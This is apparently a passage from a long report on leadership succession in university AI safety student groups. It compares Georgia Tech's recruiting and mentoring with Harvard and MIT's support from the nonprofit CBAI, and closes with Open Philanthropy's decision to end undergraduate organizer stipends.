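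Both groups found a successor, so the two cases can't show how much the founders' planning improved their chances. UBC also had advantages unrelated to planning, including a very large university and growing interest in the subject. Its founders had chosen to start the group, while the Oxford leader had accepted a job that somebody had to do. A founder's enthusiasm is hard to pass on, and by the middle of their first year UBC's successors may have seen the work more as the Oxford leader did.

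The clearest practical difference was how much work one person had to hand over. At UBC, the program leads had already been doing their jobs for a term, and the founders could leave most of those jobs with them. At Oxford, people owned individual projects, but the leader had kept the routine work that connected them, and the successor had to take on all of it at once.

Neither account includes the successors' side. A departing leader can judge whether someone agreed to take over and seemed capable, but a bad handover may only become visible in the autumn, when the new leaders try to recruit. UBC's founders wrote while they were still handing over, so their description of "capable successors" is a prediction. The Oxford leader wrote after the handover was complete, which makes their judgment somewhat stronger evidence, though the successor might have described the handover differently.

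## Georgia Tech: how one group trains its next organizers

The AI Safety Initiative (AISI) at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in Atlanta, looks for new organizers every term, whether or not anyone is about to leave. Its organizers published retrospectives for 2024–25 and 2025–26, so readers can compare the group's plans with what it did the following year. Yixiong Hao, who helped write both, was still co-director in April 2026, whereas the Oxford and Vancouver leaders wrote about groups they had left or were leaving.

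### From a reading course to a ten-member board

In spring 2022, Georgia Tech's effective altruism group, then about six months old, ran a semester-long reading course on AI safety for 33 people. Roughly 30 of them were new to the group. The organizers reported afterward that about 15 participants planned to work in AI safety.

AISI began the same year. In an April 2026 news article, Georgia Tech names Gaurav Sett as AISI's founder but doesn't mention the course, and it's unclear whether Sett took part in it. Some participants probably joined AISI, but the course may not have led directly to its founding.

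Sett earned a bachelor's and a master's degree at Georgia Tech before moving to RAND, a policy research organization, according to the RAND staff profile *Gaurav Sett*. The group's first handover is its least documented, since it isn't clear when Sett stopped leading AISI or who came next.

Yixiong, then a second-year computer science student, was co-director by late 2024. Yixiong used that title in an account of an AI safety contest the group had run at AI ATL, a student hackathon that Georgia Tech dates to the week of 25 October. Someone else presumably shared the job, but the account doesn't name them.

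By April 2026, the other co-director was Rocio Perales Valdes, a second-year student, and the pair led a board of ten. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv's retrospective on 2024–25, lists eleven organizers but not Perales Valdes. Unless that list was incomplete, Perales Valdes joined the team and became co-director in less than a year.

The two co-directors are a year apart in school, so they should graduate in 2027 and 2028. If they stay that long, AISI won't have to replace both in the same spring. The timing also fits Antonio's rule, under which the search for Yixiong's successor should have begun between late 2025 and spring 2026. *AISI Fall Kickoff*, an event notice from the group, invited students to meet its board and hear about new fellowships on 3 September 2026.

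### How a participant becomes an organizer

Yixiong and Parv estimate that over 90% of AISI's organizers and engaged members first took its introductory fellowship, but that fewer than 20% of fellows become engaged members. In 2024–25, the group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, who met for ninety minutes a week for six weeks. The organizers therefore know to look for successors among the fellows, but have to find a few people among a hundred or more.

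AISI deliberately recruits first-years, partly because most haven't settled on a career and partly because they can organize for more years. It also recruited through a hackathon, which drew about 50 people in sixteen teams. Yixiong and Parv say about half of them later took the fellowship or became engaged members.

During the fellowship, the organizers look for people who have impressive achievements in their own field, think clearly about strategy, and change their plans when the evidence changes. They also look for reliability, the only one of these qualities that has much to do with running a club. If they looked for nothing else, AISI could end up short of organizers, like Oxford's group.

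When the organizers find someone promising, they recommend research projects, send the person to workshops and say directly that they would make a good organizer. In 2025–26, they also took some of these members on a policy trip to Washington and to a conference in Berkeley. Telling people they would be good at the job avoids Turker's mistake at the vegan club.

Leaders of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative also hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with newcomers, which the group calls probably the most underused tool that student groups have. That is about 60 over a 15-week term, enough to reach most of the term's fellows. The conversations help the organizers learn what someone believes about AI and what is stopping them from changing careers. They also select for motivation and make it less likely that a good candidate drifts away before anyone has asked them to help.

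Organizers also meet each other this way. They say that in many groups the core organizers know little about one another's interests and plans. If they knew more, they might learn early that a colleague was tired or applying for jobs, something the Oxford leader found very hard to bring up.

The organizers invite promising fellowship graduates to join the team each term. In 2025–26, candidates first did operational work together in a two-week trial, and the group kept those who did it well enough. The trial shows how quickly people reply and finish tasks, whether they get on with the team and whether they will put in real hours. The organizers say applications and interviews reveal little of this.

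The two-week trial is the step that most directly helps the group avoid ending up with clever but disorganized members. Two weeks is too short, though, to show whether someone will still answer email during final exams. The organizers say the trial has worked well so far, but they don't report how many people have taken it, how many passed, or how many of those who passed are still organizing.

The group then pairs each new organizer with an experienced one in what it calls a big-little system. The pairs meet for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two, or between two and eight hours over a term. This spreads the handover across the whole time the two overlap, so less depends on the last weeks before graduation. It also gives a struggling newcomer someone to tell before they quit.

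Yixiong and Parv also advise groups to keep written instructions for every recurring task, a directory of contacts, and essays like their own that record what organizers have learned. Guides help most with jobs like booking a room, and a new organizer can still ask their partner how to persuade a hesitant professor.

New organizers do most of the routine work. The group thinks a research lead shouldn't be filling in finance spreadsheets, or a policy lead handling the logistics of fellowship applications. This protects senior people from the overload that wore out the Oxford leader and gives newcomers a real part of the group to run.

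The arrangement works only if newcomers keep arriving and then move on to more interesting work. Someone who spends a year on spreadsheets may learn little about AI safety and may leave before they are ready to lead. The organizers recognize this risk and say that newcomers should be deepening their understanding of the field while they do the routine jobs.

### Applications, attendance and placements in 2025–26

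AISI ran a technical and a policy fellowship in each term of 2025–26. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reports these numbers:

| Fellowship | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% | 28 | 30 |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% | 5 | 17 |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% | 50 | 18 |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% | 11 | 10 |

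The group received 359 applications, more than twice the previous year's figure, and accepted about 169. The acceptance rate rose in spring mainly because far fewer people applied. In autumn, the organizers had too little capacity and turned away several applicants they now think were excellent. They advise other groups with promising applicants to run more cohorts, because selection is unreliable. If the group turns away a good first-year in autumn, it could also lose three years of that student's help as an organizer.

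In autumn, AISI accepted 27% of undergraduate applicants, compared with 37% of master's students, 43% of doctoral students and 33% of non-students. The gap may simply reflect how much applicants already knew. But Yixiong and Parv had also announced in 2025 that the group would put more effort into graduate students, because a first-year needs at least two years to become technically skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. That makes sense if the aim is to get people into the field quickly, but it helps less with succession, since a master's student may be gone within two years.

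By the end, technical cohorts had shrunk to about half their starting size and policy cohorts to about 85%. If these rates applied to everyone accepted, about 100 of the 169 completed a course. The organizers think five or six is the best size for a discussion, so they now suggest starting technical cohorts with 10 to 12 people. They are also considering having fellows do the readings during sessions, as Oxford and UBC did, because many weren't reading at home.

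The group says it has 50 to 100 active members, a range wide enough to suggest that "active" has no strict definition. More than 15 members moved into paid fellowships or full-time jobs, which the organizers call an outlier for the group. The destinations included Anthropic's fellowship, a team at Meta, and MATS, a research mentoring program for people entering AI safety. The organizers don't say how many of these were permanent jobs and how many were fellowships lasting a few months.

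### What did not keep people involved

In March 2025, AISI started technical training groups based on materials from ARENA, a course that trains people to do AI safety research. ARENA had few places and seemed aimed at working professionals, so the organizers offered students a version with regular meetings and mentoring on request. Eight people had joined by the time Yixiong and Parv wrote about it, and most of them planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. Online attendance was already a problem, and the organizers planned to meet in person and provide food the following term.

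About 40 people eventually took part, and only two of them still work with the group. The organizers closed the program and concluded that nobody can run such a demanding curriculum with so little contact. They replaced it with two- or three-hour workshops on a single subject, which take much less work. One on AI security drew 22 fellows.

Keeping two in 40 participants is a poor result for a group that needs organizers, but a participant who learned the material and went into research elsewhere would also count as a loss. The organizers say only that the new workshops achieve similar outcomes for motivated people.

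Research projects did somewhat better. The organizers suggested ideas, sorted people into teams and mentored them, but they expect only two of the six projects to produce something publishable, and both took much longer than planned. Participants and the organizers managing them said they lacked time. The group also noticed that people could join a project without any upfront effort and then do very little. In a work trial, by contrast, candidates have to do some of the work before they get the position.

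In another attempt, the organizers had fellows choose mentors from SPAR, a program that matches students with AI safety researchers, and spend a week or two developing a proposal. AISI offered to help the fellows contact the mentors, but none went on to pursue a project.

The organizers aren't sure that they should fix this. They suspect that losing students who need to be pushed may be useful, because people who work in AI safety eventually have to act on their own. This argument applies better to future researchers than to future organizers. A student who wouldn't start a research project alone might still be very good at running a weekly meeting, but would have little reason to stay if the group offered only research after the fellowship.

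### An organizer who left for METR

Parv Mahajan became an organizer after Yixiong had dinner with him and brought him into the team over the following week. By mid-2025, he was leading AISI's work with outside partners. He then took the Astra Fellowship, a research program in Berkeley, and became chief of staff to the president of METR, an organization that tests what advanced AI systems can do. AISI presents this as one of its three main successes from one-to-one meetings.

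In taking the job, Mahajan also left the group's leadership. The group can't take all the credit for the job, because METR's *Parv Mahajan* says he had earlier worked at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, a laboratory with defense ties, testing whether AI models posed chemical, biological or nuclear dangers. METR doesn't mention whether he had finished his degree, so his departure may have coincided with graduation.

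AISI seems to have absorbed the loss easily. Parv was one of eleven organizers, and Yixiong, who had worked closely with him, stayed. The work with outsiders continued in 2025–26, when the organizers met about eight new professors, although they don't say who took over his role. Parv also kept in touch, and is one of nine people who signed AISI's second retrospective, dated 24 July 2026. Yixiong, Alec and Eyas from the earlier team also signed it, as did newer members such as Perales Valdes and Ishan Khire, who had joined as a first-year after attending one general meeting. There is no sign that SafeAI@Penn had a team like this when Chen took a job at xAI.

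AISI's organizers say that alumni connections help them find speakers. Rae She, who graduated in 2023 and works on staff development at METR, returned to speak at a kickoff meeting that 52 people attended, according to Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's *GT AISI Kickoff + METR Presentation*. Her talk covered how to contribute to AI safety without doing technical work, which may have appealed to students who would make good organizers.

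Even so, more than 15 placements in a year is a lot for a group with ten board members. AISI doesn't report how many of the 15 were organizers. But its organizers give their best people both kinds of encouragement, telling them to apply for outside opportunities and telling them to help run the group, so some of its strongest leaders are likely to leave first. (Whether their new work does more good than organizing is a separate question.)

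The number of new organizers a group needs each year is its total number of organizers divided by the average number of years they stay. A group with ten organizers who stay two years needs five new ones a year, or about seven if jobs and fellowships shorten the average stay to eighteen months. At British Columbia, one of the first 32 participants wanted to facilitate the following term. If the same share of AISI's 169 fellows became organizers, the group would gain about five a year, which is enough if organizers stay two years but not if they stay eighteen months.

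Losing Yixiong could be harder on the group than losing Parv. Yixiong appears in all three success stories that AISI attributes to one-to-one meetings. Yixiong recruited Parv, and the two of them listened to the research plans of Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student who went on to MATS and is now starting an organization. Andrew joined through a friendship with Yixiong and a pizza with another organizer. The group can easily hand on the trial and the pairing as routines, but a talent for noticing people and inviting them to dinner may be harder to pass on.

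Yixiong told the university that one student could do little directly in the next three to five years, and would achieve more by convincing capable people to work on AI safety. This is a good reason to keep organizing through a degree, but some newer organizers may not share it. In *arguments for and against me dropping out* (2026), a Georgia Tech student who began organizing in their first year weighs leaving university to work on AI safety full-time. The student was probably an AISI organizer, since the post thanks Khire for comments. They list their current responsibilities as a reason to stay, and planned to decide by the end of 2026.

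### Whether a smaller group could copy it

Georgia Tech is an unusually good place to find organizers. It is a large technical university whose online master's in computer science alone has more than 10,000 graduates. In 2025–26, AISI received 99 applications from master's students and 36 from doctoral students, and held five speaker events in autumn and three in spring. It also had money from Open Philanthropy in 2024–25, the year Yixiong and Parv recommended paying facilitators a stipend to attract qualified people.

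The university has become more supportive too. The group has faculty advisers and a free conference room for its fellowships and co-working. More than six professors have said they would contribute to an AI safety research center, and the dean of computing has approved the idea. Professors usually stay much longer than students, so a center could preserve contacts and knowledge through several changes of student leadership. But Penn had such a center when SafeAI@Penn stopped, and the center's faculty didn't keep the student group going.

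The group itself reported all of the recruitment and placement figures, and no similar group that skipped the trial or the pairing is available for comparison. The placements are especially hard to interpret because the organizers say that nearly everyone who completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. Some of them would probably have found these positions without AISI, and the group may largely be identifying people who were already likely to enter the field.

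The trial and the pairing were also new when the organizers praised them. Neither appears in the account of 2024–25, and the group had survived at least one change of leader by then. At most, they can help explain how the group coped with the past year's departures.

Both methods cost little money, but they need a large enough team. A group with two organizers can hold one-to-one meetings, write down its procedures and give candidates two weeks of real work, but it can't keep routine jobs away from its senior people because it has nobody else to do them.

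## Harvard and MIT: student groups with professional staff beside them

Unlike the group at Georgia Tech, the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, get help from a separate nonprofit with paid staff. The nonprofit receives grants for them, does some of their administration and plans their weekend workshops.

Students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2022 and later renamed it the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). In early autumn 2022, about 15 students from Harvard and MIT were meeting weekly to read papers. Within three months they had built two large organizations, AISST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which the organizers wrote at the end of that term, reports that more than 230 people applied for an introductory fellowship, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending.

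### A workload that no student could inherit

The organizers attribute the growth partly to "mostly full-time attention from several organizers". More than a dozen people each spent over ten hours a week starting the programs, opening an office at Harvard and running two large retreats. That is at least 120 hours a week, or three full-time jobs, and about ten times what UBC AI Safety's autumn program took. Even so, the organizers reported stress, duplicated work and confusion about who was doing what.

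A student with exams can't take on a job like that, so the groups had to shrink or hire someone. In December 2022, four people announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit to support local students who wanted careers in AI safety. Three of them, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin and Xander Davies, had spent the autumn building the student groups. They advertised for full-time staff, including a possible co-director and an operations director, and planned a machine-learning bootcamp for January. The founders could now stop running the student groups and still stay in touch with them.

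### What the nonprofit does and who pays for it

CBAI describes itself as the fiscal sponsor of both groups in *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, its profile on the fundraising site Manifund. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project that isn't a registered charity itself. Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*, a listing for grant seekers, calls the arrangement "Model A", in which the project is legally part of the sponsor and any employees work for the sponsor. If the listing is right, AISST and MAIA are legally programs of CBAI, although MIT also recognizes MAIA as a student group.

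This solved a practical problem at Harvard. According to Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024), AISST had about 60 members and a large office in March 2024, but the university had not yet recognized it as a student organization. A group without that status would have had trouble signing a lease or employing anyone.

Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money on record. Its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* describes an early grant for courses and outreach that covered both groups. Later grants were for particular groups, beginning with one for an office lease at Harvard. Good Ventures is the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) dates a grant for Harvard's programs, and its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) dates the largest grant.

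| Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably February 2023 | $387,741 | CBAI's courses and outreach, including both groups | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably March 2023 | $151,678 | Lease on the Harvard group's office | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach at Harvard | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | Operating costs and office at MIT | Good Ventures |
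| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of both groups | Good Ventures |

The five grants total nearly $2.9 million. The two from late 2023 come to $1,162,470, almost exactly the amount of the October 2024 grant, so the two groups together probably cost about $1.2 million a year. That is a guess from the spacing of the grants, since the records don't give the period each one covers. It would be an unusually large budget for two student clubs, and it paid for much more than the staff.

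### The jobs that stayed with students

Members still teach the introductory courses. In autumn 2026, each section of MAIA's eight-week fellowship had about ten people and two facilitators, whom MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes as top members with experience in AI safety research. AISST members, including older undergraduates and graduate students, lead its technical fellowship, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. AISST also runs a policy fellowship, to which MAIA sends its students.

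MAIA's executive board decides who becomes a member. Applicants should normally have finished the fellowship or done equivalent work. Since members help run the workshops, discussions and hackathons, the board is also choosing many of the people who could later replace it. Students from other universities and independent researchers in the Boston area can apply too, so someone who graduates from MIT but stays nearby doesn't have to leave the group.

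MAIA has also paid someone to do the dull work that Oxford's leader did unpaid. *MAIA Co Operations Director Role*, an undated advertisement by MAIA's operations director, Gatlen Culp, offers $40 an hour for a co-director of operations. The co-director would work at least seven hours a week while the fellowship is running and three at other times, with up to 40 available for larger projects. The duties are to look after the office, book rooms, print readings, pick up food, let in latecomers and maintain the group's records.

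The co-director post included a succession plan. Culp thought he would probably step down or move up soon, and the co-director would then become the full operations director. Until then, the two would share the work and cover for each other, and Culp would teach the newcomer to use the group's software. This resembles Georgia Tech's pairing of new organizers with experienced ones, except that the newcomer is paid and knows from the start which job they may take over.

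The reporting lines were loose. Culp writes that MAIA's director could take charge of the co-director's work but tended not to, and that Annie Barnett of AISST, the Harvard group, was partly in charge of the pay. Barnett also managed food deliveries for MAIA's meetings, and so did administration for both groups, though it isn't clear whether Barnett was a student, a CBAI employee or both.

### Harvard after its first organizers

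Gabriel Wu, a Harvard undergraduate, was AISST's director by March 2024. He had once told Naomi Bashkansky, another member, that he couldn't see himself leaving the academic path for more hands-on work in AI safety. She replied that he was one of the few people able to make a difference and so had a duty to do that work, even if academia would be more comfortable. By the time Harvard Magazine interviewed them, he was planning a career in AI safety, and she was running AISST's technical programs.

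Bashkansky had come up through the group. In autumn 2022, she organized weekly socials where newcomers met more experienced people, and a year and a half later she was co-running an introductory reading group and leading weekend machine learning training. This is close to the path Antonio's advice implies. It is less clear how Wu became director and how AISST chose him.

Some of the people who built the groups had left by then. Sam Marks, who organized the large fellowship of autumn 2022, was working on AI safety at Anthropic by summer 2024, according to AISST (2024). The deputy director, Nikola Jurković, was an intern at METR that summer. AISST counted more than 24 papers and policy reports its members had released since June, so research attracted people at Harvard at least as strongly as it had at Oxford, where it caused a shortage of organizers.

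Wu, Jurković and Bashkansky were all in the class of 2025, so AISST faced losing its director, deputy director and head of technical programs in one spring. Younger members such as Cole Salvador (class of 2026) and Rowan Wang (class of 2027) had research experience, but it isn't clear whether either took a leading role.

AISST survived this handover. In September 2025, the Berkman Klein Center's *Open House Handout* (2025) introduced it to new students as a community drawn from technical, law and policy programs. The Harvard center, which studies the internet and society, had collaborated with AISST on a speaker series that spring. In early 2026, AISST was taking applications for another round of its introductory fellowship. The programs continued, but it isn't clear who succeeded Wu or how well the handover went.

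### MIT's turnover

At MIT, most of the leaders between 2022 and the current board are undocumented. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* lists Anna Krolik as director, with different people in charge of the fellowship and operations, four other board members and nine organizers. An October 2026 copy of MIT's club register also lists Krolik as president. None of the people the 2022 account credits with running programs is now a board member or organizer, so the whole team has changed in four years.

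The register lists 127 members for MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), while the group claims on its home page to have more than 300 active members and over 1,300 people on Slack. Sixteen named people share the work, which gives the group some protection against losing one director, whether or not it has paid help.

### CBAI in 2025 and 2026

CBAI began by supporting students and has since taken on more work of its own. It launched a paid summer research fellowship in 2025. A second round, for up to 15 full-time fellows, ran from February to April 2026, as advertised in the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. For summer 2026, it offered fellows $10,000 for nine weeks, plus free housing for those from elsewhere.

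Student workshops were still a large part of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's (CBAI) plans in 2026. *Workshops and Events Lead*, a job advertisement from that year, describes a role planning and running the Harvard-MIT AI Safety Workshops. CBAI held five a year in Essex, a town north of Boston, each with about 40 participants and ten guests from AI companies and research organizations. The new employee would work with AISST and MAIA to raise the number to eight. CBAI set aside half of a full-time post for the workshops, and the other duties included monthly networking events.

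MAIA and CBAI also run CAMBRIA, an in-person bootcamp that follows the ARENA curriculum and takes place outside term. Georgia Tech gave up its ARENA groups, which had too little contact and kept very few participants. CAMBRIA has experienced teaching assistants, and MAIA also hires them for its other ARENA training. It is unclear whether more of CAMBRIA's participants go on to organize.

### The case for permanent staff

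Staff can preserve knowledge after every student who had it has graduated. Some practices at Harvard and MIT have lasted that long. The 2022 organizers found that discussions improved when participants read during the meeting, over a meal, so they lengthened their sessions to two hours. Four years later, both groups still ran two-hour sessions with free food, and MAIA's fellows still had no work outside the sessions. But the 2022 organizers also wrote the method down and shared it widely, and students could have passed it on without CBAI.

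Staff may not remember a group's history either. CBAI said in 2026 that it would quadruple its team. Even if nobody left, three quarters of the enlarged team would be new, and a third-year student might know more about AISST's past than the person hired to help it. AISST's page for its spring 2026 fellowship still said that the group had run four rounds, the last in autumn 2023. Small errors like this are common on student websites, and having a nonprofit nearby evidently doesn't prevent them.

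The evidence on office space is stronger. In autumn 2022, Harvard's group had an office, while MIT's met in classrooms scattered around campus. Attrition was significantly higher at MIT, and the organizers listed the lack of an office as one likely reason. They also suspected that MIT's later start, fewer groups of friends taking part together, and a dislike of reading groups there contributed, so the office may explain only part of the gap. Both groups now have offices. UBC's organizers spent their whole first year struggling to find rooms. If an organization can keep a lease from year to year, later student leaders don't have to find rooms themselves.

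The effect of funding is harder to separate from the effect of staff. A nonprofit can receive large grants that a funder would hesitate to give to a student who is about to graduate, and its staff can do the accounts. But a student group without employees nearby could also use its university's finance office or a fiscal sponsor elsewhere.

Staff should be most useful in summer, because the students disperse. AISST's members spent the summer of 2024 in San Francisco, London, Washington and several other cities. Both groups still offer an introductory fellowship in summer. MAIA's is online, and each section has one facilitator and about six fellows instead of two facilitators and ten fellows, so members can run it from wherever they are. CBAI's employees spend at least part of the summer on CBAI's own research fellowship, so they may not be the ones who keep the student programs going.

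USC's group started the same autumn without a nonprofit nearby, and it had apparently lapsed by 2026. In a comment on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, one of its founders wrote that the group had many of the same challenges but nobody with the research experience of Harvard's doctoral students. The comparison suggests that a nearby nonprofit helps, but the lack of doctoral students could also explain why USC's group lapsed.

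### The case against permanent staff

The first objection is that the groups depend on one funder. Every grant in the table came through Open Philanthropy, and MAIA still names the same funder. Two months after the October 2024 grant, Open Philanthropy decided to stop paying undergraduate organizers. It kept supporting MAIA, but the decision shows how quickly one organization's change of mind can affect student groups at many universities.

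How much this matters depends on how often the money stops and how much that hurts the group's chance of survival. Suppose a group has a 75% chance of getting through a year without staff and a 95% chance with them. If the money stops, suppose its chance that year falls to 40%, because the students have lost their office and have never done the accounts. If the probability that the money stops is q, the group's overall chance is 0.95(1 − q) + 0.40q, which is higher than 75% as long as q is below about 36%. On these invented numbers, staff improve the group's chances unless the funder withdraws more often than about one year in three. But AISST and MAIA would lose their support in the same year, whereas two independent groups would seldom fail together.

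Staff support may also keep students from learning to run a group, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 2022, nearly all the facilitators were doctoral students or professional researchers, and one organizer admitted that most ordinary members were not in a position to facilitate. Members had little to do apart from weekly meetings and end-of-term retreats. By 2026, the groups' own members were leading the fellowships, the activity from which most groups draw their next leaders.

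Students seem to have lost control of the retreats. Jeyapragasan and Levin organized the first two while helping to run the groups, but CBAI's new employee would take over the venue, speakers, budget and logistics. A later president might never have negotiated with a venue. This would be awkward if CBAI closed, but retreats aren't essential to a group's survival in the way that recruiting and teaching members are.

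Outside control is the hardest objection to test. MAIA calls CBAI its "parent organization", although CBAI is a separate charity. CBAI wanted its workshops lead to be mainly responsible for choosing participants, in collaboration with the two groups. Those choices affect who meets researchers from Anthropic or METR, and so who is likely to go into direct work. CBAI might favor promising researchers when a student board would rather invite a second-year who could be the group's next director.

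However, MAIA's board still controls membership, and Culp describes a director who seldom intervened. Neither group's public pages mention a disagreement with CBAI, but they probably wouldn't mention one, since students have little reason to criticize the organization that manages their money.

The more likely problem is that CBAI shifts its attention away from the student groups. It now calls itself a research organization, and its fellowships compete for staff time with the workshops and administration that students rely on. The fellowships may also draw away student organizers. The spring fellowship is full-time and runs during term, so an organizer who won a place would have to set aside both the group and their courses.

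### A programme manager at Oxford

Oxford's group, OAISI, has a simpler arrangement. It lists James Lester, a master's student in economics, as president and Juliana Eberschlag as programme manager. Eberschlag works on operations, community building and program design. Her title suggests a staff position, though it isn't clear whether OAISI pays her.

If it does, Oxford has put the employee on the committee instead of in a separate nonprofit. This is much cheaper than CBAI, and the experienced person works more closely with the students who need help. A master's student will usually be gone within two years, so a programme manager who stays longer could introduce the next president to the people Lester knows. But one employee can resign, and then the group would have to replace both its president and the person who remembers how it has been run, possibly in the same summer. CBAI can spread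 that risk over several people because it serves two universities. The regional organizers that Kairos plans to appoint would have the same advantage.

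## Open Philanthropy's decision to stop paying undergraduate organizers

Few AI safety groups have the support of a nonprofit like CBAI or a programme manager. Between 2022 and 2024, more groups had help from Open Philanthropy, which paid stipends directly to their organizers. In December 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that it would stop offering stipends to undergraduates. The decision was controversial because the funder's own surveys had found that stipends made organizers more motivated and that paid organizers worked longer hours.

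### Who paid organizers before Open Philanthropy

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was paying some organizers of effective altruism groups by 2018, through its Community Building Grants. It stopped taking most new applications in August 2020 to assess the program. The next year, it limited its university grants to a short list of "focus universities". CEA wrote in *CEA's community building grants are becoming more targeted* that it chose them mainly for their record of producing very influential graduates, such as Nobel laureates and politicians. By autumn 2021, the list had 17 universities, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford and Penn.

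The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that 13 of the 17 groups at these universities had a funded organizer for 2021–22, up from six the year before. That summer and autumn it approved 24 grants, which paid for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time jobs, an average of about 12 hours a week per grant.

Organizers elsewhere could apply to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which took on these applications in May 2021 at CEA's request. *Funds are available to fund non-EA-branded groups*, by Buck Shlegeris and Claire Zabel, extended the offer to other kinds of group, including ones that dealt only with AI. Shlegeris managed grants at the EAIF, and Zabel worked at Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity. They suggested that organizers ask for $20 to $50 an hour, depending on the cost of living, and urged people to apply even if they were happy to volunteer. Few groups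 outside effective altruism applied. Another fund manager later recalled more than 25 applications from effective altruism groups over a few months, and fewer than three from each of several other kinds of group.

In autumn 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replaced its university grants with full-time jobs. It planned to employ "Campus Specialists" at focus universities for at least two years, with US starting salaries of $66,900 to $80,000, and to pay students as part-time interns. CEA justified the expense partly by pointing to Stanford's effective altruism group, which went quiet in 2016 after people graduated and moved away, and had only one active member for a few years. CEA also admitted that its earlier grants had lasted just a year at a time, so organizers struggled to plan ahead and some feared losing their income.

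A specialist who stayed two years could have helped a group through at least one change of student leaders, but the program ended within a year. The Centre for Effective Altruism wanted most recruits to start by June 2022, according to its job advertisement, *Campus Specialist*. By mid-August it had closed the program. It explained that it had tried to support new university groups, established ones and city groups at once. Organizers at the established groups rated its help about 85% as valuable as the help they got from other organizations, and its weekly remote calls with specialists had worked less well than it hoped.

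CEA sent organizers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy, and on 18 August 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) did the same. The EAIF had too few staff and thought Open Philanthropy could consider the decisions more carefully. It warned applicants that the new funder might be stricter, since the EAIF had accepted just under 85% of university groups and Open Philanthropy was accepting about 68%. The EAIF also recognized that if one funder made most of the decisions, that funder's mistakes would affect many groups at once.

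The EAIF already relied on Open Philanthropy for some of its money. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) projected that the fund would award more than $5 million that year. It had received only $1.4 million in donations by November, and the report said it might need large donors such as Open Philanthropy to cover the difference. The fund's withdrawal therefore removed a second group of grant evaluators, but may not have removed much independent money.

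### The case for paying students in 2022

Open Philanthropy opened its University Organizer Fellowship to groups at any university in the world, including AI safety groups. By early August 2022, it had evaluated 78 organizers and offered funding to 47. It reports a total of $6,798,374 for 2022 to 2024 and lists more than 100 places where it supported groups. It doesn't separate AI safety groups from effective altruism groups, or stipends from event funding, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total paid AI safety organizers for their time.

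When the program was new, Bergal and Zabel, both then at Open Philanthropy, explained the reasons for paying organizers well. Organizers had to teach difficult subjects, mentor other students and manage their friends, often without a manager of their own, and the best of them had other opportunities. The funder's research also suggested that student groups had done a lot to bring people into the work it cared about, and that some groups had done far more than others. Better pay might attract the organizers responsible for that difference.

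Zabel thought, for example, that raising pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. For one organizer working 300 hours a year, the raise would cost $4,500. At five points, the funder would spend $90,000 for each additional group that was very strong for a year. Zabel wasn't sure that pay would have this much effect, but called it an experiment worth trying for a few years.

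She also worried that money might attract people who didn't share the group's goals. They would be more likely to leave abruptly for a better offer, which would be a serious problem for a group with one or two leaders. But she had also heard of promising people who were put off by low pay, some of whom took paths the funder thought less valuable.

Bad publicity was another concern. In 2022, Zabel preferred explaining an unusual decision to avoiding a good one for fear of disapproval. She also expected pay to surprise people less in an AI safety group than in an effective altruism group, because they associate AI with the highly paid technology industry and because AI safety groups don't claim to have found the best possible use of money.

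### What a stipend was worth

Open Philanthropy typically paid undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain. Other part-time organizers, including graduate students, received somewhat more. Someone who worked ten hours a week for 30 weeks would have worked 300 hours:

| Part-time organizer | Hourly rate | Pay for 300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| US undergraduate | $21–27 | $6,300–8,100 |
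| US non-undergraduate | $25–32 | $7,500–9,600 |
| British undergraduate | £15–19 | £4,500–5,700 |
| British non-undergraduate | £18–23 | £5,400–6,900 |

Most grantees worked 15 hours a week or less. At 15 hours, a US undergraduate would have earned $9,450 to $12,150 over the same 30 weeks. Grantees weren't employees and usually received the money as a lump sum. They could spend up to a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject.

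A stipend paid about as much as a part-time job during term. Stipends for three undergraduates working ten hours a week came to between $18,900 and $24,300 a year. Open Philanthropy commonly gave groups between $2,000 and $40,000 a year for food, events and other expenses, so a group that lost its stipends could lose as much money as it spent on everything else.

### What changed after 31 December 2024

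On 10 December, Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that Open Philanthropy would stop funding effective altruism groups through the fellowship and pass that work back to CEA. Open Philanthropy would also stop offering stipends to undergraduates who applied after 31 December, whatever kind of group they ran.

| Support for new applicants | AI safety groups | Effective altruism groups |
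|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates' time | Ended | Ended |
| Graduate students' time | Continued | Ended |
| Full-time organizers who weren't students | Continued | CEA had already taken over |
| Food, events and retreats | Continued | CEA took over |

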